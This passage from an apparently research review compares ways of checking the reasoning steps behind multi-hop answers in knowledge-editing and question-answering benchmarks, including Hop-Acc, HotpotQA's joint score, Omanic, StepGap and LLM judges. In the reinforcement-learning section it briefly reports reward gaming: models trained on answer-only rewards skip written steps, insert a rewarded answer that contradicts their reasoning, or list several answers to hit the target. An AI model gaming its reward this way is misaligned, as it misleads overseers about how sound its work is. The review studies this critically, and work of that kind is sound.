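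These results also help separate skipped hops from wrong facts. KEDKG can seldom skip a hop, so most of its off-path answers should involve a wrong entity or a name that the checking program doesn't accept. These off-path answers make up only 4% to 5% of its right answers on MQuAKE-CF-3K, depending on the model.

The gap between KEDKG's accuracy and its Hop-Acc stayed small even when the method made many more mistakes, which suggests that the gap isn't small just because KEDKG has fewer chances to be lucky. Lu and colleagues replaced parts of the search with a general program for comparing sentences, which made it find the wrong edits far more often. With Llama-2, accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K fell from 66.8% to 35.2% when they replaced the part that identifies the subject, and to 20.0% when they replaced the part that identifies the relation. Hop-Acc fell to 31.6% and 16.0%, so the gap was 3.6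 and 4.0 points with the weakened methods, compared with 3.1 points with the full one.

The chance of a right answer when the path is wrong, g, is 9% for the full KEDKG method and about 5% for both weakened versions. With the same model and dataset, g is 19% for PokeMQA and 26% for MeLLo. The comparison is loose because the methods make different kinds of mistakes, but it suggests that wrong facts seldom lead to right answers on MQuAKE-CF-3K, and that most of the gap for PokeMQA and MeLLo came from skipped steps or copied answers.

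Some evidence from Wang and colleagues points the other way. They changed only the search in MeLLo and PokeMQA, grouping the edits into clusters and matching each sub-question against questions a model had written in advance for each edit. On MQuAKE-CF-3K with a DeepSeek model, PokeMQA's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, and its hop-wise accuracy rose from 29.8% to 43.6%. The off-path share of its right answers fell from 29% to 15%, and MeLLo's fell from 32% to 21%. If a better search alone can lower these shares, some of the off-path answers probably came from missed edits rather than skipped hops.

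Wang and colleagues' numbers need some caution. Hop-wise accuracy is higher than multi-hop accuracy in 7 of their 80 pairs, which is impossible if a matching path has to end in the right answer. Two of the seven look like copying errors, because the hop-wise scores for MeLLo with Llama-3.1 on MQuAKE-T, 61.92% and 81.64%, are exactly those listed for DeepSeek. In another pair, PokeMQA has an accuracy of 33.4% and a hop-wise accuracy of 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small model found the right evidence at each step but failed to combine it into a final answer. That explanation works only if their score leaves out the final answer, which would make it a different measure from Hop-Acc.

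### Longer chains and wrong pictures

The gap can grow very quickly with the number of hops. Yuan and colleagues broke down the results of their method for picture questions by length. These are the figures for LLaVA with the original pictures:

| Hops | Accuracy | Hop-wise accuracy | Off path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3% | 53.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 52.3% | 35.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 52.3% | 18.0% | 66% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 9.3% | 82% |

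Hop-wise accuracy inevitably falls somewhat as chains get longer, because there are more steps to get wrong. If each hop succeeded independently 73% of the time, the rate implied by the two-hop score, then 21% of the five-hop cases would be right at every step. The actual figure is less than half that.

More surprisingly, accuracy stayed at about 52%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that several valid paths may lead to the same answer, and that accuracy may not reflect differences in reasoning quality. A longer chain also gives a wrong path more chances to rejoin the right one. Yuan and colleagues describe accuracy as fairly stable for all models, but MiniGPT-4's fell from 53.6% on two-hop questions to 24.1% on five-hop ones.

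Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how often a wrong entity leads to a right answer. The method completed the first hop, recognising who or what is in the picture, in 63.9% of cases with the original pictures, but in only 55.0% with different pictures of the same people and things. The share of cases that began with the wrong entity therefore rose by about 9 percentage points, while LLaVA's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, from 53.8% to 51.3%. It would have fallen by almost 5 points if LLaVA had answered those extra cases with average accuracy when using the original pictures, and if a wrong entity had always led to a wrong answer.

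A skipped hop can't explain this, because the extra failures were in identifying the right entity. A less troubling explanation is that LLaVA may sometimes have recognised the person itself and recovered from the mistake, since it receives the picture again at later hops.

### No results for current frontier models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Hop-Acc for a current frontier model. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to split the questions. Wu and colleagues ran MeLLo and PokeMQA on DeepSeek-V3, a large model, but reported only final-answer accuracy. In June 2026, Chan and colleagues made hop-wise accuracy their primary score to reduce the effect of coincidental successes, but they tested a small model, Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues present their method as both more consistent and more accurate. The method answers every sub-question, so they could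 have checked those answers, but their main results give only final-answer accuracy.

The gap may be smaller in stronger models. On MQuAKE-CF-3K, MeLLo's off-path share was about 70% with Llama-2 and Vicuna and 50% with GPT-3.5, while PokeMQA's fell from 31% with Llama-2 to 16% with GPT-3.5. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, splitting the questions with Gemini instead of Llama-2-7B lowered the off-path share from 51% to 44%, with LLaVA answering in both cases. A model that follows instructions better will skip fewer of the steps the prompt asks for. But a stronger model may also be better at getting the answer without those steps, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

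### Rewarding the answer or the steps

The experiments described so far compare finished methods. Wu and colleagues instead looked at how the two kinds of score change during training. They used an ablation study, which adds or removes parts of a method one at a time to measure what each contributes.

They started by fine-tuning a model on 718 worked examples written by a larger model. Each example first restates the edits, then lists the sub-questions, answers them in turn and gives a final answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answered questions from MQuAKE-CF that weren't in the test set. A program scored each output, and the training made high-scoring outputs more likely. Wu and colleagues added the parts of this score, or reward, in the following order:

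1. The outcome reward measures how far the words of the final answer overlap with those of the right answer.
2. The format check gives any output that breaks the layout a score of −1 and ignores everything else in it.
3. The hop reward is for writing the right number of sub-questions.
4. The sub-answer reward is proportional to the share of intermediate answers that are correct.
5. The decomposition reward is for sub-questions close in meaning to the benchmark's own.

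For an output that passes the format check, the complete reward is

R = αR_process + (1 − α)R_outcome,

where R_process combines the last three rewards and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the steps count compared with the answer. The table shows the model's scores on MQuAKE-CF-3K after each addition, averaged over tests with different numbers of distractors.

| Training | Final answer right | Layout right | Number of sub-questions right | Intermediate answers right |
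|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.9% | 84.9% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| + outcome reward | 94.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| + format check | 95.6% | 99.8% | 39.8% | 29.7% |
| + hop reward | 95.4% | 100.0% | 90.2% | 78.2% |
| + sub-answer reward | 95.6% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| + decomposition reward | 95.5% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 87.2% |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by 13 points, but the intermediate answers barely improved. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen only the improvement. The later rewards raised the score for intermediate answers from 16.3% to 87.2%, while accuracy rose by less than a point because it was already at 94.7% and had little room to rise.

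The score for the number of sub-questions fell from 21.1% before the outcome reward to 19.0% after it, while the score for intermediate answers rose by about two points. Wu and colleagues cite the 19.0% and describe the outcome reward as a "deceptive trap" that "collapses" the integrity of the model's reasoning, but the model wrote hardly any good steps even before the reward.

The layout did get clearly worse, which may explain the small fall in the other score. Suppose that an output with a broken layout automatically fails the check on the number of sub-questions. Then the model wrote the right number in 21.1 ÷ 84.9, or 25%, of the well-formed outputs before the outcome reward, and in 19.0 ÷ 73.5, or 26%, afterwards. On this assumption, the steps that the program could read got no worse. The table supports the claim that training on answers alone can greatly improve the answers without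 improving the written steps, which is weaker than the claim Wu and colleagues make.

The poor steps at the start may have come from the worked examples. Wu and colleagues describe the questions used for these examples as multi-hop in one place and one-hop in another. If many had only one or two hops, the model had few examples of writing three or four sub-questions.

The hop reward counts sub-questions and ignores whether their answers are correct, yet it raised the share of correct intermediate answers from 29.7% to 78.2%. Evidently the model could already answer most of the sub-questions but hadn't been writing them down. So the low scores in the first rows reflect missing steps more than false ones, as in the Buckcherry run. The sub-answer reward, which is given for correct facts, added only another nine points.

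Training can also produce an answer that conflicts with the steps before it. *EtCon* (2025) describes two outputs from a different editing method, which also uses reinforcement learning. One model, trained without a reward for consistency, reasoned correctly, inserted the answer that the training rewarded, and immediately corrected itself. Another, trained without a penalty for extra text, gave several answers, which improved its chances of including the right one. Both are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such outputs occurred. A check that looked only for the rewarded answer could have counted the first output as right, even though the model's reasoning led to a different answer.

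## Other ways to check the steps behind an answer

Hop-Acc needs a benchmark with a known chain of entities and a model that writes each entity on its own line. Many multi-hop questions don't fit, including comparison questions that have no chain, and many models now search for information and reason in free text. Researchers have checked the steps behind such answers against sentences that people marked as evidence, answers to annotated sub-questions, the documents a question requires, and the text the model retrieved.

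### Sentences marked as evidence

Scoring evidence together with the answer predates Hop-Acc by five years. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write roughly 113,000 questions from Wikipedia paragraphs and mark the sentences needed to answer each one. A system has to give the answer and pick out those sentences. One question asks which band a musician had played in before joining Mother Love Bone, identifying him only as the member who died shortly before the band released the album "Apple". Reaching the answer, Malfunkshun, takes five marked sentences from two paragraphs.

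The strict joint score gives a point only if the answer and the set of sentences both match exactly. A more lenient version uses precision P, the share of what the system gave that is right, and recall R, the share of what it should have given that it gave. Each is multiplied across the two tasks:

P_joint = P_answer × P_evidence and R_joint = R_answer × R_evidence,

joint F1 = 2 × P_joint × R_joint ÷ (P_joint + R_joint).

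Suppose a system answers Malfunkshun and picks four sentences, three of which are among the five marked ones. Its joint precision is 3/4, its joint recall is 3/5, and its joint F1 is 67%. If its answer shared no words with the right one, all three scores would be zero, however good its evidence was.

Yang and colleagues' own system, reading two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones, got the answer exactly right for 45.5% of questions, but got both the answer and the set of sentences exactly right for only 12.0%. About three-quarters of its right answers came with the wrong set of sentences. These answers weren't necessarily all lucky, because people often disagree about whether one more sentence is needed. Crowd workers scored against one another reached only 52.3% on the strict joint score, against 82.6% on the lenient one.

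Systems soon improved on the joint score, mostly by choosing sentences better. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) lists a system, QFE, that raised the strict joint score on the development questions from 11.6% to 35.4%. Its rate of exact answers rose by 9 points, while its rate of exact sentence sets rose by 37. Systems that answer about equally well can also differ in how well they choose sentences. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) reports two systems with answer accuracies of 49.5% and 49.7%, whose strict joint scores were 22.3% and 14.6%.

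The joint score is still in use. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a method that improves GPT-4o's instructions using lessons from earlier runs. When the lessons covered only how to reach the answer, the answers improved but the choice of sentences got worse.

Unlike Hop-Acc, the joint score works on questions without a chain. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, 27 were comparisons, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A model can guess "yes" to a question like this and be right half the time, but it is unlikely to guess which sentences support the answer. The score's weakness is that it doesn't show how the model reasoned from those sentences. In Yang and colleagues' system, a separate classifier picked them, and a model could pick all the right ones but misread them.

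### Answers to annotated sub-questions

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from PokeMQA, provides 967 four-hop test questions, each with its sub-questions and their answers. One asks which political party in the country of the author of the play *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people. The sub-answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

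This question doesn't follow a single chain of entities. The model needs both the 35 and Ireland for the last step but can find them in either order, so Hop-Acc would have to impose one. *Omanic* instead asks each sub-question separately, with four answer options and the correct answers to earlier sub-questions filled in.

The team tested 25 models, none of them among the strongest available in December 2026. These are the results for three of the newest, answering either directly or after writing out their reasoning:

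| Model | Reasoning written out? | Whole question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 49.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 70.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 55.4% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 73.1% | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 44.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% |
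| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 72.6% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% |

(The paper gives 73.1% as the best score on the whole questions, but its fuller tables include 77.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.1.)

Gu, Tong and colleagues say that final-answer scores hide two things, the first of which they call a knowledge floor. On questions where a model got every sub-question right, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on the whole question by 21.9 points. On questions where it got three sub-questions wrong, the gain disappeared (−0.7 points). Written reasoning helps a model combine facts it already knows, but can't supply missing ones. Even when a model got every sub-question right, its direct answers to the whole question were right only about 60% of the time, so many of those failures came from combining the facts incorrectly.

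The second is that errors build up along the chain. To measure this, the team also fed each model its own earlier answers instead of the right ones. Without written reasoning, the error rate on the fourth step was then 33.0%, 4.7 points higher than with the right answers filled in. So errors carried over from earlier steps account for a fairly small share of the errors on the fourth step. Even the 4.7 points are uncertain, because the step scores listed for the 15 models in this comparison average to a 34.7% error rate with the right answers filled in, which is already higher than 33.0%.

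Developers can use these scores to see whether a model lacks a fact or can't combine the facts it has. But as with single-hop accuracy, the tester finds the intermediate entities for the model. The questions also have four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4's exact-match score fell from 70.8% to 27.1% when it had to write the answer itself. Some of that drop is due to how the answers were worded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on written answers when it reasoned first, because it often put the answer in long prose where the scoring program couldn't find it.

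*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure on 480 three-hop and 166 six-hop questions in Chinese. Each tested model answered the sub-questions one at a time, again with reference answers filled in, and then answered the whole question. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. On the six-hop questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87.5% of the sub-questions and 69.5% of the whole questions right, while OpenAI's o1 got 83.5% and 72.7%.

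You et al. conclude from this gap that models struggle to combine the intermediate answers. The gap is weak evidence of this, because the whole question needs six facts and each sub-question needs only one. If o1's success on each sub-question were independent of its success on the others, it would get all six right only 34% of the time (0.835⁶). Its actual score on the whole question was more than twice as high. Its errors may have been concentrated in a few hard questions, or it may have reached many right answers without knowing all of the facts.

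The whole question can also contain a clue that a sub-question lacks. One example is about a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in the year Vladimir Putin first became president of Russia. Three people shared the physics prize in 2000, and You and colleagues accept any of them as an answer to the sub-question. The whole question asks when "this Russian scientist" died, which leaves only Zhores Alferov.

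### Setting sub-answers beside final answers

To find lucky answers, a tester has to check each question's final answer together with its sub-answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this for 300 two-hop questions in *CofCA*. They first had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages with invented names and facts, so that the tested model had to read the passage rather than answer from memory. The first two columns of figures below come from their results, as shares of all questions, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

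| Model | Right answer, both sub-answers right | Right answer, a sub-answer wrong | Share of right answers with a wrong sub-answer | Chance of a right answer when a sub-answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 45.2% | 8.9% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 36.3% | 8.0% | 18% | 16% |
| Bing Chat | 28.3% | 13.3% | 32% | 21% |
| text-davinci-003 | 17.3% | 23.1% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.0% | 23.9% | 61% | 31% |
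| GPT-3.5 | 13.3% | 17.7% | 57% | 23% |

More than half of GPT-3.5's right answers came with a wrong sub-answer, compared with only about one in six of o1-preview's. But after a wrong sub-answer, the two models were nearly equally likely to give a right answer, at 23% and 20%. The stronger model, o1-preview, had fewer right answers with a wrong sub-answer mainly because it got fewer sub-questions wrong.

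Some of these successes weren't lucky, because the table uses exact matching, which marks "Messi" wrong if the reference answer is "Lionel Messi", as Wu, Yang and colleagues point out. They also read 20 of GPT-4's right answers to four-hop questions and found that about 4 had wrong sub-answers. This is close to the 18% in the table, though 20 is a very small sample.

The table also counts the opposite failure, where a model gets both sub-answers right but the final answer wrong. This happened on 9.8% of the questions with o1-preview and 12.3% with GPT-4. Hop-Acc can't record it as a separate result, because the last entity on the path is the final answer.

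### Counting and judging hops

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people read the models' free-form reasoning and sort each run into one of seven categories, based on whether it had as many hops as the reference and whether each hop was right. They define a hop as a step that takes evidence from a new document, however much the model takes from it. The examples here are constructed from the WALL-E case and assume one document per fact.

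| Number of hops | Quality of the hops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As many as required | All correct | James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing |
| As many as required | Some wrong | Andrew Stanton, University of Glasgow, Beijing |
| Too few | All correct | James Watt, Beijing |
| Too few | Some wrong | Andrew Stanton, Beijing |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops at the end | The correct path, then the population of Beijing |
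| Too many | Irrelevant hops before or among the required ones | The film's composer, then the creator |
| Any | Misread question | The headquarters of the film's distributor |

Annotators also noted whether the model had used all the necessary documents and whether it had "overthought", for instance by checking the same fact more than twice.

Hop-Acc marks six of these seven runs as failures without distinguishing between them. The categories separate runs that skip a hop, runs that get a hop wrong, and runs that do everything required and then add something useless. An earlier version of the scheme had ten categories, including one for shortcuts, in which a run reaches the right answer through too few hops, all of them correct. The final version records the answer separately from the category, so identifying a shortcut now requires both.

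Yadav and colleagues collected 1,440 runs from six models on questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They kept 1,080 runs after removing those on questions whose answer was missing from the documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the easiest of the three datasets, most models had fully correct hops in around 80% of runs. On MuSiQue, the hardest, the larger models had fully correct hops in 45% to 65% of runs. Additional hops lowered this rate most for the smaller models. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 had fully correct hops in 53% of its two-hop runs, 16% of its three-hop runs and 9% of its four-hop runs.

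The most persistent fault was taking too many hops. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most consistent of the six models, still put irrelevant hops before or among the required ones in 45% of its four-hop runs. The annotators marked overthinking in 37% to 62% of MuSiQue runs and 12% to 41% of HotpotQA runs, depending on the model.

The paper is less clear about how often flawed runs ended in right answers. It reports that right answers came almost exclusively from runs with the required number of hops, all correct. But it also reports that accuracy on HotpotQA stayed high even though runs with too many hops were especially common there, and that DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately with far fewer fully correct runs. Both findings imply that a fair number of right answers came from flawed runs. Many of the flaws may have been harmless, since a model that adds an irrelevant hop at the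 end has already completed the required ones.

The annotators took about four minutes to read a single MuSiQue run, so the team also tried a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge. The model listed the hops in a run and then chose a category, which was about twenty times faster. Its agreement with the human annotators ranged from 46.6%, for a small model's runs on MuSiQue, to 92.6%, for a larger model's runs on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

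The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. If 80% of a model's runs have fully correct hops, a judge that always chose that category would agree with the humans 80% of the time. The judge did worst on hard questions and weak models, where there are more faults to find.

### Support in retrieved text

A model that searches for information leaves a record of what it found, and a checker can compare each step with that record without needing an annotated path. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a checker that looks for steps the retrieved text doesn't support. A language model handles the first three stages below. The last two use a small classifier trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

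1. Check that the step is about the right entity and relation.
2. If the step says that the answer can't be determined, check that the evidence bears this out.
3. Check that the retrieved text is about the right entity, and look for a relevant quotation in it.
4. Check whether the claim follows from the quotation.
5. If the final answer has no such quotation, check whether it follows from anything the model retrieved earlier.

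A failed step gets one of three labels: the claim is contradicted, the evidence is irrelevant, or a link is missing between the evidence and the claim. The suggested repairs are, respectively, to retract the claim, search again, and search for the missing link.

If a model correctly names James Watt's employer from memory, it passes Hop-Acc, but this checker should flag the step unless the model also retrieved a text that supports it. Conversely, a model might retrieve an old article that lists Lionel Messi as a Paris Saint-Germain player and repeat the outdated fact. The article fully supports that step, so only a comparison with current facts would reveal the error.

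Ji and colleagues tested the checker on 82 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered with the help of a search program. The model got 13 right. The checker flagged at least one step in 12 of those 13 runs, and in 56 of the 69 runs with a wrong answer. Ji and colleagues take the 12 flagged runs with right answers as evidence that a substantial fraction of right answers aren't fully grounded in what the model retrieved.

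Thirteen answers are too few to give a precise figure. Even if every flag were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 67% to 99%. Many flags were also wrong. Two people labelled all 181 steps in these runs, and a third settled their disagreements. The checker found 73.1% of the steps that people considered unsupported, and 71.0% of its flags were right. These percentages fit 76 correct flags and 31 false alarms among the 77 steps that people considered sound, which means the checker flagged about 40% of the sound steps.

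With that many false alarms, the checker will often flag runs that contain no faults. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, in a sound two-step run and 78% in a sound three-step run. Runs averaged 2.2 steps, so the checker would have flagged about 9 of the 13 right answers even if all of them had been perfectly supported.

The paper's own error analysis also weakens its reading of the 12 runs. It examines 12 false positives, apparently the same runs, and attributes some of them to comparison questions. In these questions the conclusion depends on several steps together, but the checker tests each step only against that step's evidence. Counting how many of the 13 runs contained a step that people had labelled unsupported would test that reading better.

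A more capable judge didn't solve the problem. When Ji and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for every stage, it flagged 87.8% of the steps and did no better than chance at telling sound steps from unsupported ones. Yet it got a higher score than the original checker, 91.4% against 81.2%, on a measure that asks only whether a run with a wrong answer has a flag somewhere. If a share w of the answers is wrong, a checker that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of w on this measure, so its F1 is

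2w ÷ (1 + w).

With 69 wrong answers out of 82, that comes to 91.4%, exactly what GPT-5-mini scored.

One of the team's examples shows how a judge can go wrong. The question is how many passengers an airline in Whitehorse, Canada, handled in 2012, and the retrieved text gives 294,000 for the terminal. A version of the checker that used a language model throughout labelled this a contradiction, because an airline isn't a terminal. Ji and colleagues think an earlier stage biased the later one by putting this distinction into the prompt. The classifier in the final version receives only the quotation and the claim, and it accepted the step. They consider that correct because only one airline operates from the terminal.

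A noisy checker can still be useful in training. Using its flags as a reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exact-match accuracy from 32.1% to 35.4%, averaged over three training runs. But the same reward lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.1% to 25.4%.

### Research agents and their evidence

*PANINI-DR* (2026) applies the same idea to research agents, which are models that carry out many searches and then write up an answer. It multiplies the credit for an answer by 1 if every part of the answer matches something in the collected evidence, and by 0 if any part is missing, though it can give partial credit for answers that are lists. A fixed program does the matching, so no model has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. But a match proves little about the reasoning. In the WALL-E case, any retrieved page that mentioned Beijing would count as a match, including one that had leaked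 the answer.

*VeriGraph* (2026), which deals with agents that analyse data, reports answer accuracy separately from a "grounding rate", for which a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient to support each claim. This is more demanding than matching words, but it brings back the errors of a model judge. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) sets a stricter target for training, requiring each output to have a readable format, a right answer, and reasoning that is consistent and grounded in the cited documents. In *SAFE* (2026), a verifier checks each step while the model is still working, so it can catch a false intermediate fact before the next step builds on it.

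All of these checks take the retrieved text as given. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent can support every claim with a citation and still reach the wrong conclusion because its searches missed the documents that would have changed it.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, take questions that a model answers correctly, remove the evidence for a particular hop, and count how often the model can no longer find the answer. If it still answers correctly, it didn't need that evidence, perhaps because it had memorized the fact or could take a shorter route. A check that only looks for supporting text would miss this, since the text is there whether or not the model needs it.

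### What each check costs and allows

| Check | Human work | Fixed format for the steps? | Accepts another valid path? | Needs a model as judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop-Acc | None beyond building the benchmark | Yes | No | No |
| HotpotQA's joint score | Marking sentences, once per question | A list of sentences | Only if it uses the same sentences | No |
| *Omanic*'s step scores | About 19 minutes per finished question | No | Not tested | No |
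| The Chinese benchmark's step scores | Two reviewers per question | No | Accepts several answers to some sub-questions | Yes, three |
| Hop categories | About 4 minutes per run on hard questions | No | In part, since extra hops have their own categories | Only to save time |
| StepGap | Labelling a sample to test the checker | Separate steps with their searches | Yes, if the retrieved text supports it | Yes |
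| *PANINI-DR*'s matching | None beyond the reference answers | A record of the evidence | Yes | Only to extract the answer |

Reviewing the 967 questions in *Omanic* took some 300 hours, which works out to about 19 minutes per question. The review only has to be done once, however many models are tested, whereas labelling runs by hand has to be repeated for each new model. At four minutes per run, labelling 967 runs would take about 64 hours per model.

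A language model judge can do this labelling cheaply, but its errors matter more as lucky answers become rarer. Suppose that 5% of a strong model's right answers were reached through wrong steps, and that the judge flags all of these but also 10% of the rest. It will flag 14.5% of the right answers, and about two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. Counting every flag as a lucky answer would make lucky answers seem nearly three times as common as they are.

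Hand-labelling a random sample of runs makes it possible to correct for this. If the judge flags a share F of all right answers, and the sample shows that it flags a share c of the lucky ones and a share a of the sound ones, then the true share of lucky answers is

(F − a) ÷ (c − a).

In the example, this gives (0.145 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 5%. The correction works well only if c is much larger than a and the sample is large enough to measure both. The sample also has to come from the same model and the same kind of question, because a judge's accuracy can vary between settings. The judge in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* agreed with people 92.6% of the time in one setting and less than half the time in another.

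## When a path check rejects sound reasoning

Hop-Acc can also reject sound reasoning, even though it doesn't depend on a judge. It accepts one sequence of entities per question, so a model fails if it reaches the right answer through true facts that the benchmark doesn't list, or if it writes a listed entity in an unexpected way. Sometimes the benchmark's sequence is wrong.

### Five ways to fail with true facts

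The runs in this table are constructed. Each reaches the right answer and contains nothing false under the edits. The paths leave out the subject of the question, which always comes first.

| Cause | Question | Gold path | Stated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another valid decomposition | On which continent is Messi's club? (An edit moves Messi to Arsenal.) | Arsenal, Europe | Arsenal, England, Europe |
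| Two hops merged into one fact | On which continent is the home country of WALL-E's creator? (An edit names James Watt.) | James Watt, Great Britain, Europe | James Watt, Europe |
| An alias | Where does the employer of WALL-E's creator have its headquarters? | James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing | James Watt, Glasgow University, Beijing |
| Several true objects | What is the capital of the home country of Apple's founder? (An edit makes Chicago the US capital.) | Steve Jobs, United States, Chicago | Steve Wozniak, United States, Chicago |
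| A format slip | The headquarters question again | James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing | "James Watt, a Scottish engineer", University of Glasgow, Beijing |

Merging hops is riskier than it appears in the table. A model that remembers a combined fact, such as the continent James Watt came from, learned it before the edits. If either of the merged hops has been edited, the combined fact is probably out of date. Merging from memory is therefore safe only when two neighbouring hops are both unedited. By Gu and colleagues' counts of hops and edits, that is possible in at most 826 of the 3,000 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K: 356 three-hop cases with one edit, and 470 four-hop cases with one or two. It is never possible in a two-hop case, because at least one hop is edited.

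The Apple founders case arises because many relations have more than one true object. Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, point out that earlier editing benchmarks mostly treat each sub-question as having a single answer. Films have several actors and companies have several founders, but a gold path includes only one of them.

Format slips are most common in small models. Cheng and colleagues tested MeLLo and PokeMQA on Qwen2.5-3B with one edit at a time. The methods scored only 3.8% and 3.1%, partly because the model often failed to write its answers in the expected layout. Zhong and colleagues suspect the same cause for the scores below 1% that they got when they tested the editing method DeepEdit on two models of about seven billion parameters. These scores are for final answers, so a format slip can make a check reject a right answer as well as a right path.

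Gu and colleagues don't report how many paths Hop-Acc rejected for each cause, so their figures don't show how many of PokeMQA's off-path answers were false alarms.

### Is a skipped hop a fault?

Gu and colleagues treat a skipped hop as a fault. They acknowledge that in the Buckcherry run the model "appears to successfully combine two facts", but one aim of Hop-Acc is to test whether a model follows the demonstrated procedure.

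Insisting on the procedure also has a practical benefit, because a model that skips a hop can give the wrong answer if that hop has been edited. MeLLo and PokeMQA search the edit memory once for each sub-question, so they never look up a hop that has no sub-question. Suppose a further edit makes James Watt a citizen of Japan. If the model generates a sub-question about Watt's country, it will probably find this edit and answer Asia. If it goes straight from Watt to his continent, it searches with a question about continents and may miss the citizenship edit, in which case it answers Europe.

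But someone may want to know only whether the answer rests on valid facts. By that standard, a run that goes from James Watt to Europe is sound, and it seems harsh to mark it the same as a run that names the wrong creator.

Whether a model writes a step also depends on the demonstrations in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues ran MeLLo with its original demonstrations on questions that require comparing two lists. None of the demonstrations contained such a comparison, and MeLLo sometimes left it out. One question was about the country of the person who directed both *Thief* and *Ali*. The model correctly named Michael Mann as the director of *Thief*, but then copied "Italy" from an edit about Mann's country as its intermediate answer. It did the same for *Ali* and answered Italy, without checking that the two films had the same director. Better demonstrations might have prevented this omission,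 so it is partly a failure of the prompt.

It would make sense to score planning and solving separately, and *Beyond the Answer* (2025) introduces a measure that grades each step on both. A skipped hop can then lower the planning score without implying that any of the facts were wrong.

### Faults in the gold paths

A path check also rejects sound reasoning when the gold path is wrong. The 998 cases whose listed answers break when all 3,000 cases' edits apply first came to light in *DeepEdit*. Zhong and colleagues later found the same number in their audit, and gave this example of how it happens:

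- One case asks who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked. The city is Helsinki, and an edit changes its official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien.
- Another case asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. The city is Helsinki again, but here the edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish.

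With both edits in memory, the right answer to the Housemarque question is Tolkien, because Finnish is no longer the language of Helsinki. The benchmark's expected answer is still Shakespeare, so a model that applies every edit correctly fails on both multi-hop accuracy and Hop-Acc.

The audit's other large category is missing wording. In 672 cases, all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer, then to the employer's religion. But the three phrasings ask what religion Mohler is associated with, which religion he follows, and which faith he identifies with, without mentioning an employer. A model that answers the question as written will give Mohler's own religion in one step, since nothing in the wording indicates that the gold path goes through his employer.

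Conflicts between edited cases affect more cases as more edits are loaded, rising from none with one case's edits to 14 with 100, 265 with 1,000 and 998 with all 3,000. Missing wording affects 672 cases in every setting. With all edits loaded, between 998 and 1,670 cases therefore have at least one of the two faults, depending on how far they overlap. In a test that uses fewer phrasings of each question, missing wording would affect at least 672 cases. The experiments in *DeepEdit* used only the first phrasing, which may be incomplete even where another is not.

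If the 672 cases could be answered only by luck, a faithful reader could score at most 77.6% with one case's edits loaded. Yet Reason-KE, the method from *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, scored 93.8% on the 3,000 cases without distractors. If it was tested on the same questions, it must have answered at least 486 of the 672 correctly, possibly because its prompt contains the relevant edits, and an edit about Mohler's employer is a strong hint that the employer matters. The audit may also have counted too many cases. It flagged a question when the wording contained none of the listed synonyms for a relation, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such lists can't be complete.

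### Repairing the benchmark

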